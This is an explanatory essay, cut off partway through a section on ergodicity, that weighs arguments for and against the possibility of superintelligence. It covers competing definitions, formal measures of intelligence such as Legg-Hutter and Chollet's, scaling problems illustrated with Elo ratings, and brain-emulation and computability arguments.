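# Can general intelligence far exceed the human level? The arguments for and against

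## The claim and where it comes from

Superintelligence is a general intelligence that far exceeds humans in virtually all cognitive fields. General intelligence is the ability to learn and solve problems across a very wide range of tasks, so a program that beats every grandmaster at chess but can do nothing else does not have general intelligence. Nobody has built a superintelligence. The claim is that a general intelligence, most plausibly an artificial one, could far surpass human ability rather than level off near it.

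Mathematicians and philosophers have discussed the idea since the early 1950s, but it has become a practical matter only recently. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) notes that many of the largest AI organisations now treat human-level AI as a target for the next decade. Anyone who expects them to succeed has to ask whether progress would stop at that level.

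### Possible, buildable, soon, dangerous

Arguments about superintelligence often conflate several claims. The in-principle claim is that no law of nature, logic or mathematics stops general intelligence from far exceeding the human level. The stronger attainability claim is that people can build such a system with knowledge, data, energy and money that they can actually get. The in-principle claim would be true even if such a system needed a computer the size of a planet and the whole output of a star, but that wouldn't support the attainability claim.

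Neither claim implies a date, so a person can think superintelligence is possible and still expect to wait a very long time for it. The subtitle of economist John Quiggin's *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026) puts superhuman AI 20 years away, "like fusion power". The comparison is a good one because nobody doubts that physics permits fusion power.

Whether such an intelligence would be dangerous is a separate question. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if researchers build it with present methods. In MIRI's argument, *The Problem* (2025), the absence of a ceiling at the human level is only the first step. The prediction of extinction also depends on two other claims, that a superintelligence would very likely pursue goals and that they would very likely be the wrong ones. Someone can consistently accept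 the first step and reject both of these claims. Great intelligence also does not imply unlimited power. Genewein and colleagues think it unlikely that AI will plateau near human intelligence, but they insist that a superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent.

### Whose level?

The meaning of "human level" depends on which humans a machine is compared with. Writers use at least three standards, and a machine could meet one while falling well short of the next.

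The lowest standard for human level is the median person. Genewein and colleagues use it to define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI system roughly as capable as a median person on most cognitive tasks. They expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many things, because current models already are.

A higher standard compares the machine with the best person in each field. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, requires a superintelligence to far outperform the best people in almost every field, including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skill. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that defeated the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, does not qualify, because it was good only at chess and, Bostrom adds, was not vastly better at it than the best people.

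The most demanding standard, from Genewein and colleagues, requires a superintelligence to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years. Such a group is about the size of a whole research field or a large corporation. The experts may use only the technology of 2010. Some such limit is needed because experts with unlimited tools could build a superintelligence and give it the problem.

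How surprising the claim is depends on whether the comparison is with individuals or with organisations. Companies and scientific communities already do things that no individual could. Bostrom does not count such groups as superintelligences, because he thinks they are too loosely integrated to be a single intellect and perform badly in many fields. But their existence makes it fairly easy to believe that something could outperform the best individual. Genewein and colleagues have in mind the much larger claim that something could outperform whole organisations.

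### From Turing to MIRI

In *Can digital computers think?*, a talk that the BBC broadcast on 15 May 1951, the mathematician Alan Turing (1951) admitted that nobody yet knew how to program a computer to behave like a brain, but he was inclined to believe that someone would find out. If a machine could think at all, he said, "it might think more intelligently than we do", and even if people could still switch it off, they should feel "greatly humbled" as a species. The computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019), in his lecture *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, traces the idea of artificial superintelligence back at least to this passage. Turing offered little argument that a thinking machine might think better than people, and he seems to have found it obvious.

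In a famous passage from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, so such a machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good explained in this passage what would happen if someone built the machine, but gave no reason to think that anyone could.

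The reasons are elsewhere in the paper, which few people now read. Jeff Kaufman, who posts as jefftk (2026), had only ever seen that one paragraph cited before he read the whole paper for *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* in November 2026. He was struck by the opening sentence, in which Good says that human survival depends on building the machine early. Kaufman takes this to mean that Good feared people would otherwise kill themselves off. Good put the machine's worth at a "megakeynes", a million times the estimated value to the world of the economist John Maynard Keynes, but noted that the figure could be negative.

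Good answered an early argument for stopping at the human level. B. V. Bowden had remarked on British television in 1962 that a machine with a man's intelligence would be pointless, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could get ultraintelligence for double the cost. He did not derive the factor of two, and his reply depends on intelligence rising steeply with spending, which later sceptics dispute. The underlying idea is harder to dismiss, since there is no obvious reason why someone who has built a machine as capable as an ordinary person would run out of improvements at exactly that point.

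Good also described how such a machine might be designed. He estimated that the human cortex has about five billion neurons, each with thousands of connections, and expected computers to send pulses perhaps a million times faster than the brain does. Because the brain makes up for its slowness by doing a vast number of things at once, he thought the machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel" too, and he guessed that it would contain a very large artificial neural network. An instructor would teach it by reward and punishment, much as one teaches a child, and it would need to be very good at using ordinary language. This is a fair description of present AI systems, written six decades ago. But they don't link their artificial neurons with tiny radio transmitters, as he suggested, and no ultraintelligent machine arrived in the twentieth century, though he had thought it more likely than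 not that one would. That error casts doubt on his timing but not on his claim that such a machine is possible in principle.

In the 1980s and 1990s Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, popularised the word "Singularity" for the moment when such machines would transform human life. His 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* predicted that the technology would exist within thirty years. Vinge wrote mostly about speed and consequences, and the popular debate has since tended to treat those questions as inseparable from whether such machines are possible.

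The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Speed superintelligence is the same thinking done faster, collective superintelligence is many minds working together, and quality superintelligence is thinking of a better kind. Bostrom also considered enhancing human brains, but judged AI the most plausible route to superintelligence.

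A 2025 MIRI essay by Rob Bensinger and colleagues puts the claim most flatly: "There isn't a ceiling at human-level capabilities." Its reasons are that computers usually overtake people soon after they can do a task at all, that electronic hardware is faster than neurons and engineers can expand it, that programmers can rewrite software, and that evolution has only begun to explore the possible designs for a general mind. The essay's conclusion is more cautious than the quotation suggests. It concludes that AI is much less likely to get stuck for long at the level of the best human scientists. Genewein and colleagues consider a plateau near human intelligence unlikely at least for collectives and organisations of AI systems, which leaves open how far a single system could go.

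### The case in four premises

The arguments in this tradition share a skeleton, which has four premises. Each has its own main objection.

1. **Human intelligence is a physical process that other machinery can match.** Objection: minds do something that no machine can do, such as seeing mathematical truths, understanding or being conscious.
2. **Nothing marks the human level as a maximum.** Objection: evolution has already brought brains close to the best possible, or people can already understand anything that is understandable.
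3. **Engineers can extend machines in ways that nobody can extend a brain.** Objection: more hardware and more copies do not add up to better thinking, least of all in a system that learned from human work.
4. **No general limit lies just above us.** Objection: problems get harder, and returns to extra effort shrink, so quickly that even an enormous mind would gain little.

Critics have drawn up similar lists. Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer who thinks fear of superintelligence leads clever people astray, listed six premises in his talk *Superintelligence* (2016), published on his site, Idle Words. Four concern whether superintelligence is possible: thinking minds exist, the brain is an ordinary configuration of matter, no physical law caps intelligence at the human level, and computers still have room to become smaller and faster. The remaining two, that an AI would operate on the time scales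 of electronics and that it would want to improve itself, are needed to argue that superintelligence would arrive suddenly and alarmingly, and one can drop them and keep the other four.

Cegłowski uses a cheetah to illustrate why human intelligence may not be the limit. Someone who saw one before the industrial age might have thought that nothing could go faster, yet a motorcycle does, and evolution could never have produced a motorcycle without first producing people. Engineers may likewise be able to reach much better designs for intelligence than natural selection can. Cegłowski accepts that some natural limit probably exists, but sees no prior reason to think that people are anywhere near it. The smartest possible mind might be twice as smart as a person or sixty thousand times as smart, and he calls this an empirical question that nobody knows how to answer.

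The range matters because a factor of two is hardly a large margin. If that were the true figure, the second premise would hold but the main claim would be in trouble. Showing that the human level is not special removes one reason to expect progress to stop there, but it doesn't show how far progress could go. The case for a large margin depends on the third and fourth premises. Progress could be limited by the laws of nature or by a lack of resources, so the in-principle claim could be true and the attainability claim false. If each further gain in ability took ten times the resources of the one before, no law of nature would rule out a superintelligence, but people might never have enough resources to build one.

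### How developers make a current AI model

Several of the objections depend on how present systems learn. A model like the one behind a chatbot is a neural network, which is a very long list of adjustable numbers and a recipe for using them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. Developers start with random numbers and let a training procedure adjust them.

The first stage is pretraining, in which the network repeatedly predicts the next word or piece of a word in an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the internet. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the network's numbers slightly to make the correct continuations more probable. A network that gets good at predicting chemistry textbooks learns a good deal of chemistry in the process.

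Next comes reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward rather than by copying examples. The model attempts tasks that a computer can often check, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or a program that must pass certain tests. The algorithm then makes whatever led to the successful attempts more likely in future. A model can therefore be rewarded for using a method that no person has written down.

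Developers can also use more compute, meaning calculation, when somebody runs the finished model, which is called test-time compute. The model may write out a long chain of working before it answers, or make many attempts from which it or another program selects the best. In its basic form, test-time compute does not change the network's numbers. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, adds a fourth ingredient, agent scaffolding, which is the surrounding software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks. He judged in October 2026 that all four were still producing gains.

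Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has compared designing the learning algorithm to designing the principle of evolution. He says the algorithm, when applied to data, produces a complicated network that nobody fully understands. So developers cannot work out a model's upper limit from its design and have to train it to find out.

As of December 2026, the AI results that Genewein and colleagues list include a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum speed-ups, written in the proof-checking language Lean. They also include the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in less than two weeks. Genewein and colleagues describe current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to count as AGI. By Todd's scoring, almost every group of forecasters underestimated AI progress over the previous 18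 months.

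## What it means to be far more intelligent than humans

Everyone agrees that people are more intelligent than frogs. It is harder to say what would make a mind far more intelligent than people, because two minds can be good at different things and intelligence has no agreed unit. Unless "far more intelligent than humans" has a definite meaning, there is little point in asking whether it could apply to a machine.

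### Where the definitions set the bar

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gives the best-known definition: a superintelligence is a mind that "greatly exceeds" what people can do cognitively "in virtually all domains of interest". *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) quotes this definition to criticise it. The definition does not specify how much "greatly" means or how many exceptions "virtually" allows. Bostrom uses "strong superintelligence" for a level vastly above the combined intellectual ability of contemporary humanity, so "superintelligence" alone presumably requires much less.

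Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI distinguish two levels in *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Superhuman AI is clearly better overall than the smartest individuals at solving problems and working out what is true, though it may be only mildly better and the best people may still win at a few tasks. Superintelligent AI is so far ahead that no individual or real group of people can compete with it in any practically important domain. Yudkowsky and Soares mostly avoid the term "human-level" because it could mean several things. They point out that nobody can name the day when chess programs reached the human level, but that it had passed by the time a program could easily beat the world champion.

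Some tasks leave little room to do better than humans. Noughts and crosses ends in a draw if both players are competent, so no intelligence can beat a competent person at it. Yudkowsky's *Superintelligent* (2016) deals with such cases by requiring a superintelligence to be either significantly better than all humans or optimal, meaning that nothing could do better. A machine can far exceed people only at tasks with large headroom, which is the gap between the best human performance and the best possible performance.

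Genewein and colleagues set the highest bar: matching the work of tens of thousands of experts over ten years, which is at least 100,000 person-years of skilled work on a single problem. They add that the machine should finish perhaps ten times sooner, doing in a year what takes a whole research field a decade. They set the bar this high partly to avoid having to decide where one AI ends and a group of AIs begins, since a single superintelligence might consist of millions of copies working in parallel. They also considered defining a system as superintelligent if adding a large group of people to it makes no difference to its results. They decided against this test partly because the bar could be much higher still if people with AI assistants remain useful for a long time.

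A machine can be superintelligent under one of these definitions but not under another. Suppose a system is much better than any individual specialist in every field but no better than a large company or a research community. Bostrom's definition seems to include it. Under Yudkowsky and Soares's definition it is superhuman but not superintelligent, and it falls well short of the definition by Genewein and colleagues. An argument that establishes superintelligence in Bostrom's sense may therefore not establish it in the more demanding senses.

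### Faster, more numerous or better

Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence are different ways a mind could surpass human minds. The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubts that speed alone is much of an advantage. In a review of Bostrom's book, *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), he writes that "all that running faster does is to save you time". If one machine runs ten times as fast as another, the slower one can still do everything the faster one can, but it takes ten times as long.

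The logic is right, but people cannot wait indefinitely. A reply from MIRI, *Davis on AI capability and motivation* (2015), imagines a small community of AI scientists whose only advantage is that they think a million times faster than human scientists. They would do about 115 years of thinking in an hour and 2,700 years in a day. The advantage would be smaller where most of the time goes to something other than thinking. MIRI concedes that if a discovery requires a giant particle accelerator, the resources needed to build one may matter more than how fast the scientists think.

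A collective superintelligence has to far outperform every existing system, including companies and research communities, across many general fields. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, it is especially good at tasks that can be divided into parts, and it can be improved by adding members or organising them better. Checking a million contracts is easy to divide, but a proof that depends on one unexpected idea may hardly divide at all.

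A quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that people cannot do in practice, even if it is no faster than they are. Similarly, a thousand chimpanzees working for a thousand years would not prove Pythagoras's theorem, because they are limited by the quality of their thinking rather than by time or numbers. This form of superintelligence is the hardest to define because quality has no obvious unit, whereas speed can be measured in hours and a collective by its number of members.

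### A formula for intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) tried to put every possible mind on one scale. They compared psychologists' definitions of intelligence, looked for what these had in common, and concluded that intelligence measures an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that acts and receives information in return. An environment is anything that responds to those actions and sometimes gives a reward. In one of their examples, somebody repeatedly tosses two coins, and the player wins money by guessing the number of heads. The best guess is always one if the coins are fair, but if they are heavily biased, an intelligent player notices after a while and changes its guess.

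Their measure adds up how well the agent does in every environment that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- **π** is the agent, which is formally a rule for choosing the next action given everything that has happened so far.
- **μ** is one environment, and **E** is the set of all computable environments in which the total reward can never exceed 1.
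- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, a number between 0 and 1.
- **K(μ)** is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference computer.
- **2^(−K(μ))** is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- **Υ(π)**, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's score.

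The weights are needed because infinitely many environments cannot all have equal weight. They favour simple environments because Legg and Hutter think that intelligent agents prefer simple explanations. For example, most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula fits the same numbers and gives 58, but that answer would be marked wrong on an intelligence test.

A toy version with three environments shows that the choice of weights can change which agent counts as more intelligent. If the environments have complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits, their weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. A specialist scores 1 in the simplest environment and 0.2 in each of the others, for a total of 0.5 + 0.05 + 0.025 = 0.575. A generalist scores 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9, for a total of 0.3 + 0.225 + 0.1125 = 0.6375, and is therefore more intelligent by this measure. With weights of 0.8, 0.1 and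 0.1, the same scores give the specialist a total of 0.84 and the generalist 0.66.

The full measure has the same weakness. The length of the shortest program depends on the reference computer, much as the length of a recipe depends on the language. Switching computers changes each complexity by no more than a fixed number of bits, but complexity is in the exponent, so twenty bits change a weight by a factor of about a million. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) picked an arbitrary routine and constructed a reference computer that gives great weight to an environment where any departure from the routine ends all future reward. By that computer's weights, the routine scores close to the maximum, while AIXI, the agent that maximises the original measure, can score close to the minimum. Leike and Hutter, who is one of the measure's inventors, concluded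 that it is "entirely subjective". Their reference computers are contrived, and scores would differ less between sensible ones, but nobody has found a principled way to identify the natural choice.

The preference for simplicity causes another problem. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) notes that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet the score depends almost entirely on the simpler ones. Excellence at very complex tasks, which is what most people have in mind when they imagine a superintelligence, barely affects it. Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a trivial program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards, because Deep Blue can only play chess. They don't know where people would rank, and they wonder whether the human brain would score much higher than some learning algorithms, since it is specialised for information from human senses. The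 score also can't be computed exactly. If nobody can place people on the scale, it cannot show how far above them a machine is. Genewein and colleagues use it more modestly, as a reason to think of intelligence as a continuum on which AGI and superintelligence are regions rather than exact points.

### Ability or efficiency

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks. He does not count skill itself as intelligence, because a developer can often improve a system's skill by giving it more data or more built-in knowledge. By this definition, if two systems start with the same knowledge and practise an unfamiliar game for equally long, the one that ends up playing better is more intelligent.

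The core of his formula is a fraction, which he averages over many tasks after giving more weight to the ones that people value:

generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is high when the simplest behaviour that worked in training must change a lot to work in the test. Prior knowledge is the share of the solution that the system had at the start, and experience is the relevant new information it received while learning. Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task of difficulty 0.6, each with prior knowledge of 0.1. If one needed experience of 0.2 and the other 0.5, the first scores 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.2) = 2 and the second scores 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.5) = 1.

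Chollet's standard can reverse a ranking based on ability. If a model that has absorbed much of the internet matches a chemist who has read a few hundred books, the model is probably the less intelligent of the two by this standard. A machine could be far more capable than people and still learn less than they do from each example. Legg and Hutter's measure is closer to Chollet's than it looks, because their agent enters every environment knowing nothing about it and loses reward while it learns, so slow learners also score badly.

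Chollet's approach has its own difficulty in choosing the tasks. His ARC-AGI benchmarks consist of abstract puzzles that are easy for people and hard to solve by memorisation. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that the benchmarks may measure aptitude for such puzzles rather than general intelligence.

Chollet also rejects a universal scale of intelligence. People navigate well in two dimensions, worse in three and hardly at all in four, so he regards human intelligence as specialised and thinks any measure must specify a range of tasks. Yet he sees no prior reason why human learning efficiency should be an upper bound. In his view, a system that learned more from the same evidence, or could learn a wider range of things, would be more intelligent than humans. The claim that a system could be far more intelligent than humans can therefore make sense without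 a single scale for all minds.

### A ranking without distances

Even if everyone agreed on which of any two systems was more intelligent, they might still disagree about how much more intelligent it was. The philosopher Toby Ord makes this point in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), using chess ratings as an example.

The Elo system gives each player a number. If one player's rating is D points above another's, the odds in the stronger player's favour are 10^(D/400) to 1, counting a draw as half a win. A lead of 400 points therefore means odds of ten to one, and 800 points means a hundred to one. The rating is the logarithm of an underlying strength, and the odds between two players are simply the ratio of their strengths. Here is an imaginary program that gains 400 points every ten years, measured against an opponent who stays at 2,000:

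| Year | Elo rating | Odds of beating the opponent | Expected score per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 2,400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 20 | 2,800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 30 | 3,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

The three columns describe the same games, but the ratings rise in a straight line, the odds grow exponentially, and the expected score flattens out just below 100%. Someone could therefore argue that progress is steady, explosive or nearly over, depending on the column they choose, and Ord thinks there may be no correct scale.

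The problem affects sceptics as much as enthusiasts. Cegłowski asks whether the smartest possible mind is twice as smart as a person or sixty thousand times as smart, but the question has no answer until someone chooses a scale. On the Legg-Hutter measure, for example, no score can exceed 1. If people scored 0.6, nothing could be twice as intelligent as a person, even if the remaining 0.4 included every unsolved problem in science.

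A measure of ability can also grow to infinity without intelligence becoming unlimited. Ord gives the example of a system whose average time between mistakes grows without limit, which may only mean that its accuracy on a certain kind of task has risen from 99% to 100%. He makes a similar point about the time horizon published by METR, an AI evaluation group, which measures the length of the tasks an AI can complete by how long they take humans. An AI with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer work in the test, but it might still learn slowly from experience or lack creativity.

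### Many kinds of ability

The technology writer Kevin Kelly calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium, 2017), because he sees intelligence as a mixture of many kinds of thinking rather than a single quantity. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. A squirrel remembers the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person could do, and a calculator is better than anyone at arithmetic. Kelly expects AI to produce many alien kinds of mind, each better than us in some ways and worse in others.

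Davis makes the narrower objection that Bostrom's argument depends more than Bostrom admits on simplifying intelligence to a single number in his equations. Processing speed and memory size are single numbers, but nobody knows how they translate into intelligence. Davis expects this problem to most weaken the prediction that machines would pass quickly from the human level to far above it. The objection concerns speed, so machines could still reach the same level slowly.

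MIRI replies that Bostrom's argument never required measuring intelligence with a single number. Bostrom himself says that one could represent a mind's abilities as a surface in a many-dimensional space, and that knowing a future AI had an IQ of 6,455 would give us almost no idea of what it could do. The philosopher David Chalmers, whom MIRI quotes, avoids the word "intelligence" and bases his argument on programming ability and whatever reasoning abilities improve along with it.

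Chilson and Schwitzgebel make the most careful version of the many-dimensions objection. They accept that intelligence is the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and that it is more general the wider the range of goals and environments. But goals and environments are endless, and there is no neutral way to list and weigh them. A system that scores 3.56 on one model of general intelligence will score very differently on another that is about as plausible. This is the same problem as in the toy case, with real abilities in place of the three environments. A single number works reasonably well for people because human abilities tend to rise and fall together, which psychologists call the *g* factor. There is no good reason to expect the same pattern in a machine, so a high IQ score is much less informative about a chatbot than about a person.

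Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI "strange intelligence" because it mixes superhuman abilities with surprising failures, sometimes within one field. Genewein and colleagues call such uneven profiles jagged. Image-recognition programs, for example, can identify objects under a huge range of conditions and then mislabel a picture after changes that no person can see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think such errors no more prove that AI is stupid than optical illusions prove that people are. But the unevenness makes them doubt that one system will ever outperform us at virtually every intellectual task. They expect people to keep some advantages as long as machines work differently from brains. Some of the weaknesses they mention, such as chatbots' trouble with counting, may not last, but their argument does not depend on any particular weakness.

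### Can one mind be ahead on everything that matters?

Yudkowsky and Soares accept in *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?* that intelligence is not a single quantity, but they argue that this is also true of animal intelligence, and people still far outclass chimpanzees. This shows that a gap can be wide and obvious without a scale to measure it on. We can conclude that people are better than chimpanzees at engineering, medicine and long-term planning without deciding how to weigh spatial memory against arithmetic.

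In the toy case, a third agent that scores 1, 0.95 and 0.95 would do at least as well as the specialist and the generalist in every environment, so its weighted score would be higher than theirs for any positive weights. The choice of weights can change which of two agents ranks higher only if each does better than the other in some environment.

No agent can have that kind of lead over all possible tasks. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent can do at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in at least one. This is because for any behaviour, however stupid, some environment rewards exactly that behaviour and punishes everything else. For example, in a world where the first movement forfeits all future reward, a rock outscores any agent that moves. Bostrom's definition therefore needs a restriction such as "of interest", since without one not even people would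 count as superior to rocks.

Restricting the tasks does mean choosing them, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel object that people choose the ones they happen to be good at. They ask why apes are not the standard. This is a fair criticism of any claim to have measured intelligence itself. But someone who wonders whether machines could far exceed us usually has in mind tasks such as science, engineering, strategy and persuasion, and can list them. The squirrel's memory does not threaten the human lead on those tasks, and people who need to find thousands of acorns can draw a map.

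Kelly also argues that engineering always involves trade-offs, so a mind that does everything will do nothing as well as a specialist. But a superintelligence has to beat people, not the best specialised tool for each job, and it can use those tools itself. Kelly notes that machines as a class surpass human bodies at running, lifting and cutting, while no single machine beats an average person at everything. A crane, a racing car and a lathe do not combine into anything useful, whereas a general AI can run a chess program whenever it needs to play chess. If the AI and its tools count as one system, as they would for Genewein and colleagues, Kelly's observation about machines as a class becomes an argument for superintelligence.

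The wide gap between chimpanzees and humans is not evidence that another wide gap exists above humans. Davis asks whether a superintelligence might be to us as an elephant is to a mouse, with a much bigger brain but no comparable gain in power. MIRI answers that a millionfold advantage in speed would be far larger than any difference between elephants and mice. If such speeds are achievable, that is a reason to expect a large gap, but it depends on facts about computers rather than on the comparison with chimpanzees.

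### Which versions of the claim survive

The claim that a machine could be a thousand times as intelligent as a person cannot be defended without a good reason to prefer one scale of intelligence over others. The claim that a machine could be better than people at every possible task cannot be defended either.

A claim about performance on particular tasks does survive: one system could beat a specified group of people at virtually every intellectual task they care about, by a large margin wherever the task leaves room for one. Depending on the task, the margin might be measured in hours, money, error rates, the odds of winning or the number of experts needed to match the result. The definitions of Genewein and colleagues and of Yudkowsky and Soares have roughly this form. Their thresholds are vague, and nobody is going to test a machine against tens of thousands of experts for ten years,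 but a system could exceed the threshold by so much that the vagueness would not matter.

Because machine abilities are uneven, a system's weakest fields determine when it meets this standard. By the time it overtakes people at the last few important tasks, it will probably have been enormously better at others for years. A machine might also never meet it, and remain what the philosopher Susan Schneider calls a savant system, far better than people in some fields and worse in others. Such a system would not be superintelligent, but how far it fell short would depend on its weaknesses. Few people would care if it were worse than humans only at telling jokes and judging wine, but if it could not plan a long project or learn from its own mistakes, it would need human help to make much use of its other abilities.

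## Whether a machine can do what a brain does

The simplest argument that a machine could be generally intelligent is the existence argument. Brains are physical objects and they produce general intelligence, so at least some physical objects can produce it. Cegłowski accepts this argument in his talk on Idle Words, despite his doubts about superintelligence. He also accepts that people with enough knowledge and technology could copy the brain's structure in electronics and reproduce its behaviour. He expects most people to agree, except those who believe that a brain needs a soul or depends on something strange at the quantum level.

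The existence argument's conclusion is hard to deny but weak, because it doesn't show that anyone can build a machine with the same ability. In *Isn't there something special about humans that mere machines could never emulate?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a machine could do what a brain does. They point out that a brain consists of parts that people can study, including hundreds of trillions of synapses, the connections between neurons. Nobody understands most of what these parts do together, but that isn't evidence that no machine could do it.

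### Emulating a brain

Chalmers (2010) gives a more explicit argument in *The Singularity*. He defines emulating a brain as simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour, and AI as a system at least as intelligent as an average person.

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.
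4. So there will be AI, unless something stops people from using that capacity, such as a disaster or a decision not to.

The first premise means that the brain is a complex system whose parts behave and interact according to laws. Every other organ seems to be a machine in this sense, and Chalmers sees no reason to make an exception for the brain. One could deny the premise by holding that a non-physical mind influences the brain in ways that no machine could reproduce. Chalmers has some sympathy with the weaker view that consciousness is non-physical. He finds little evidence for the stronger one, but he doesn't consider the question entirely settled.

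Chalmers gives two arguments for the second premise. He argues that a computer can in principle simulate microscopic physical processes as closely as anyone likes, and that a good enough simulation of a machine's microscopic processes emulates the machine. His practical argument is that scientists understand biological machines better every decade and have met no obvious limit. The practical argument is much weaker, because steady progress does not guarantee success. Chalmers himself reported that most neuroscientists thought the popular timetables for brain emulation too optimistic.

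The third premise is nearly true by definition if behaviour is the test of intelligence. Some philosophers object that an emulation might behave exactly like a person and understand nothing. Chalmers disagrees but sets the objection aside, because a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it understood anything.

The argument does not require the AI to be a digital computer. The physicist Roger Penrose holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers replies that engineers might then build a machine that uses the same processes.

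His second argument is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too. An opponent can answer that evolution needed extraordinary luck, or a history too long and complicated for anyone to repeat. Even if the opponent is right, evolution shows that producing a brain doesn't require a theory of how brains work.

### What a universal computer can simulate

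Writers on both sides appeal to the Church-Turing thesis, often to support claims that don't follow from it. A Turing machine is an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape by following a fixed list of instructions. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine if it has a description of that machine on its tape. Ordinary computers are universal in this sense, except that their memory is finite.

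The Church-Turing thesis, which Alonzo Church and Alan Turing reached independently in the 1930s, is that a Turing machine can carry out any effective method. An effective method, such as long division, is a finite list of exact instructions that a person could follow with pencil and paper, without insight or ingenuity, to get a result in a finite number of steps. The thesis therefore concerns what people can calculate by rote. The philosopher John Searle wrote in 1992 that it follows "trivially" from the thesis that a digital computer can simulate the operations of the brain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997, revised 2023), the arguments Church and Turing gave do not support any such claim about physical systems.

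The physicist David Deutsch proposed the principle that a universal computer operating by finite means can perfectly simulate every finite physical system, in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* (1985). By a perfect simulation, he meant that with the right program, no possible experiment could distinguish the computer from the system. An ordinary digital computer can't perfectly simulate the systems of classical physics, because they vary continuously and so have more possible states than the computer has possible inputs. Deutsch therefore described a universal quantum computer and argued that, as far as anyone knew, it could simulate every real finite system.

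A weaker version of the principle requires only that a Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any chosen accuracy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this version an open question. In 1981, the mathematicians Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed that a wave obeying the standard wave equation can start in a state that a computer can calculate, then evolve in a way that no computer can calculate. But nobody knows whether that starting state is physically possible.

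In *Does fermion doubling make the universe not a computer?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson regards the trouble physicists have had simulating certain particles on a grid as a technical problem with technical solutions. Some people took this trouble to mean that the universe is not computable, but Aaronson points out that whether known methods can simulate known physics is a different question from whether any computer could simulate any physical process.

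If Deutsch's principle is true, there is a program that would make a suitable computer behave like a given brain. The principle doesn't provide the program or limit how large and slow the computer would have to be. It therefore supports the in-principle claim only up to the human level and hardly supports the attainability claim. Logic alone can't prove the principle. Deutsch compares it to the conservation of energy, which physicists accept because their well-tested theories all conform to it.

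### Systems that nobody can model

The philosopher Barry Smith and the AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe think that even if a program could do what a brain does, nobody will ever be able to write it. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, October 2026) is their latest statement of the case. They are materialists about the mind, but they argue that the body and its surroundings form a complex system, meaning one that keeps evolving, constantly exchanges energy with its environment, depends on context and has no fixed set of possible states. In their view, mathematics can describe such systems only partially and for limited purposes. Computers run algorithms, which implement mathematical models, so if nobody can construct an adequate model of human intelligence, no amount of compute will reproduce it.

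The formal part of their argument concerns ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average over one very long history equals the average over all possible histories:

lim (T → ∞) (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt = E[X]

The left side is the long-run average of some quantity X along a single history, and E[X] is its average across all possible histories. Rolling a die is ergodic, since one die rolled a million times gives the same average as a million dice rolled once. A process is non-ergodic if the long-run average does not exist or can differ from E[X].

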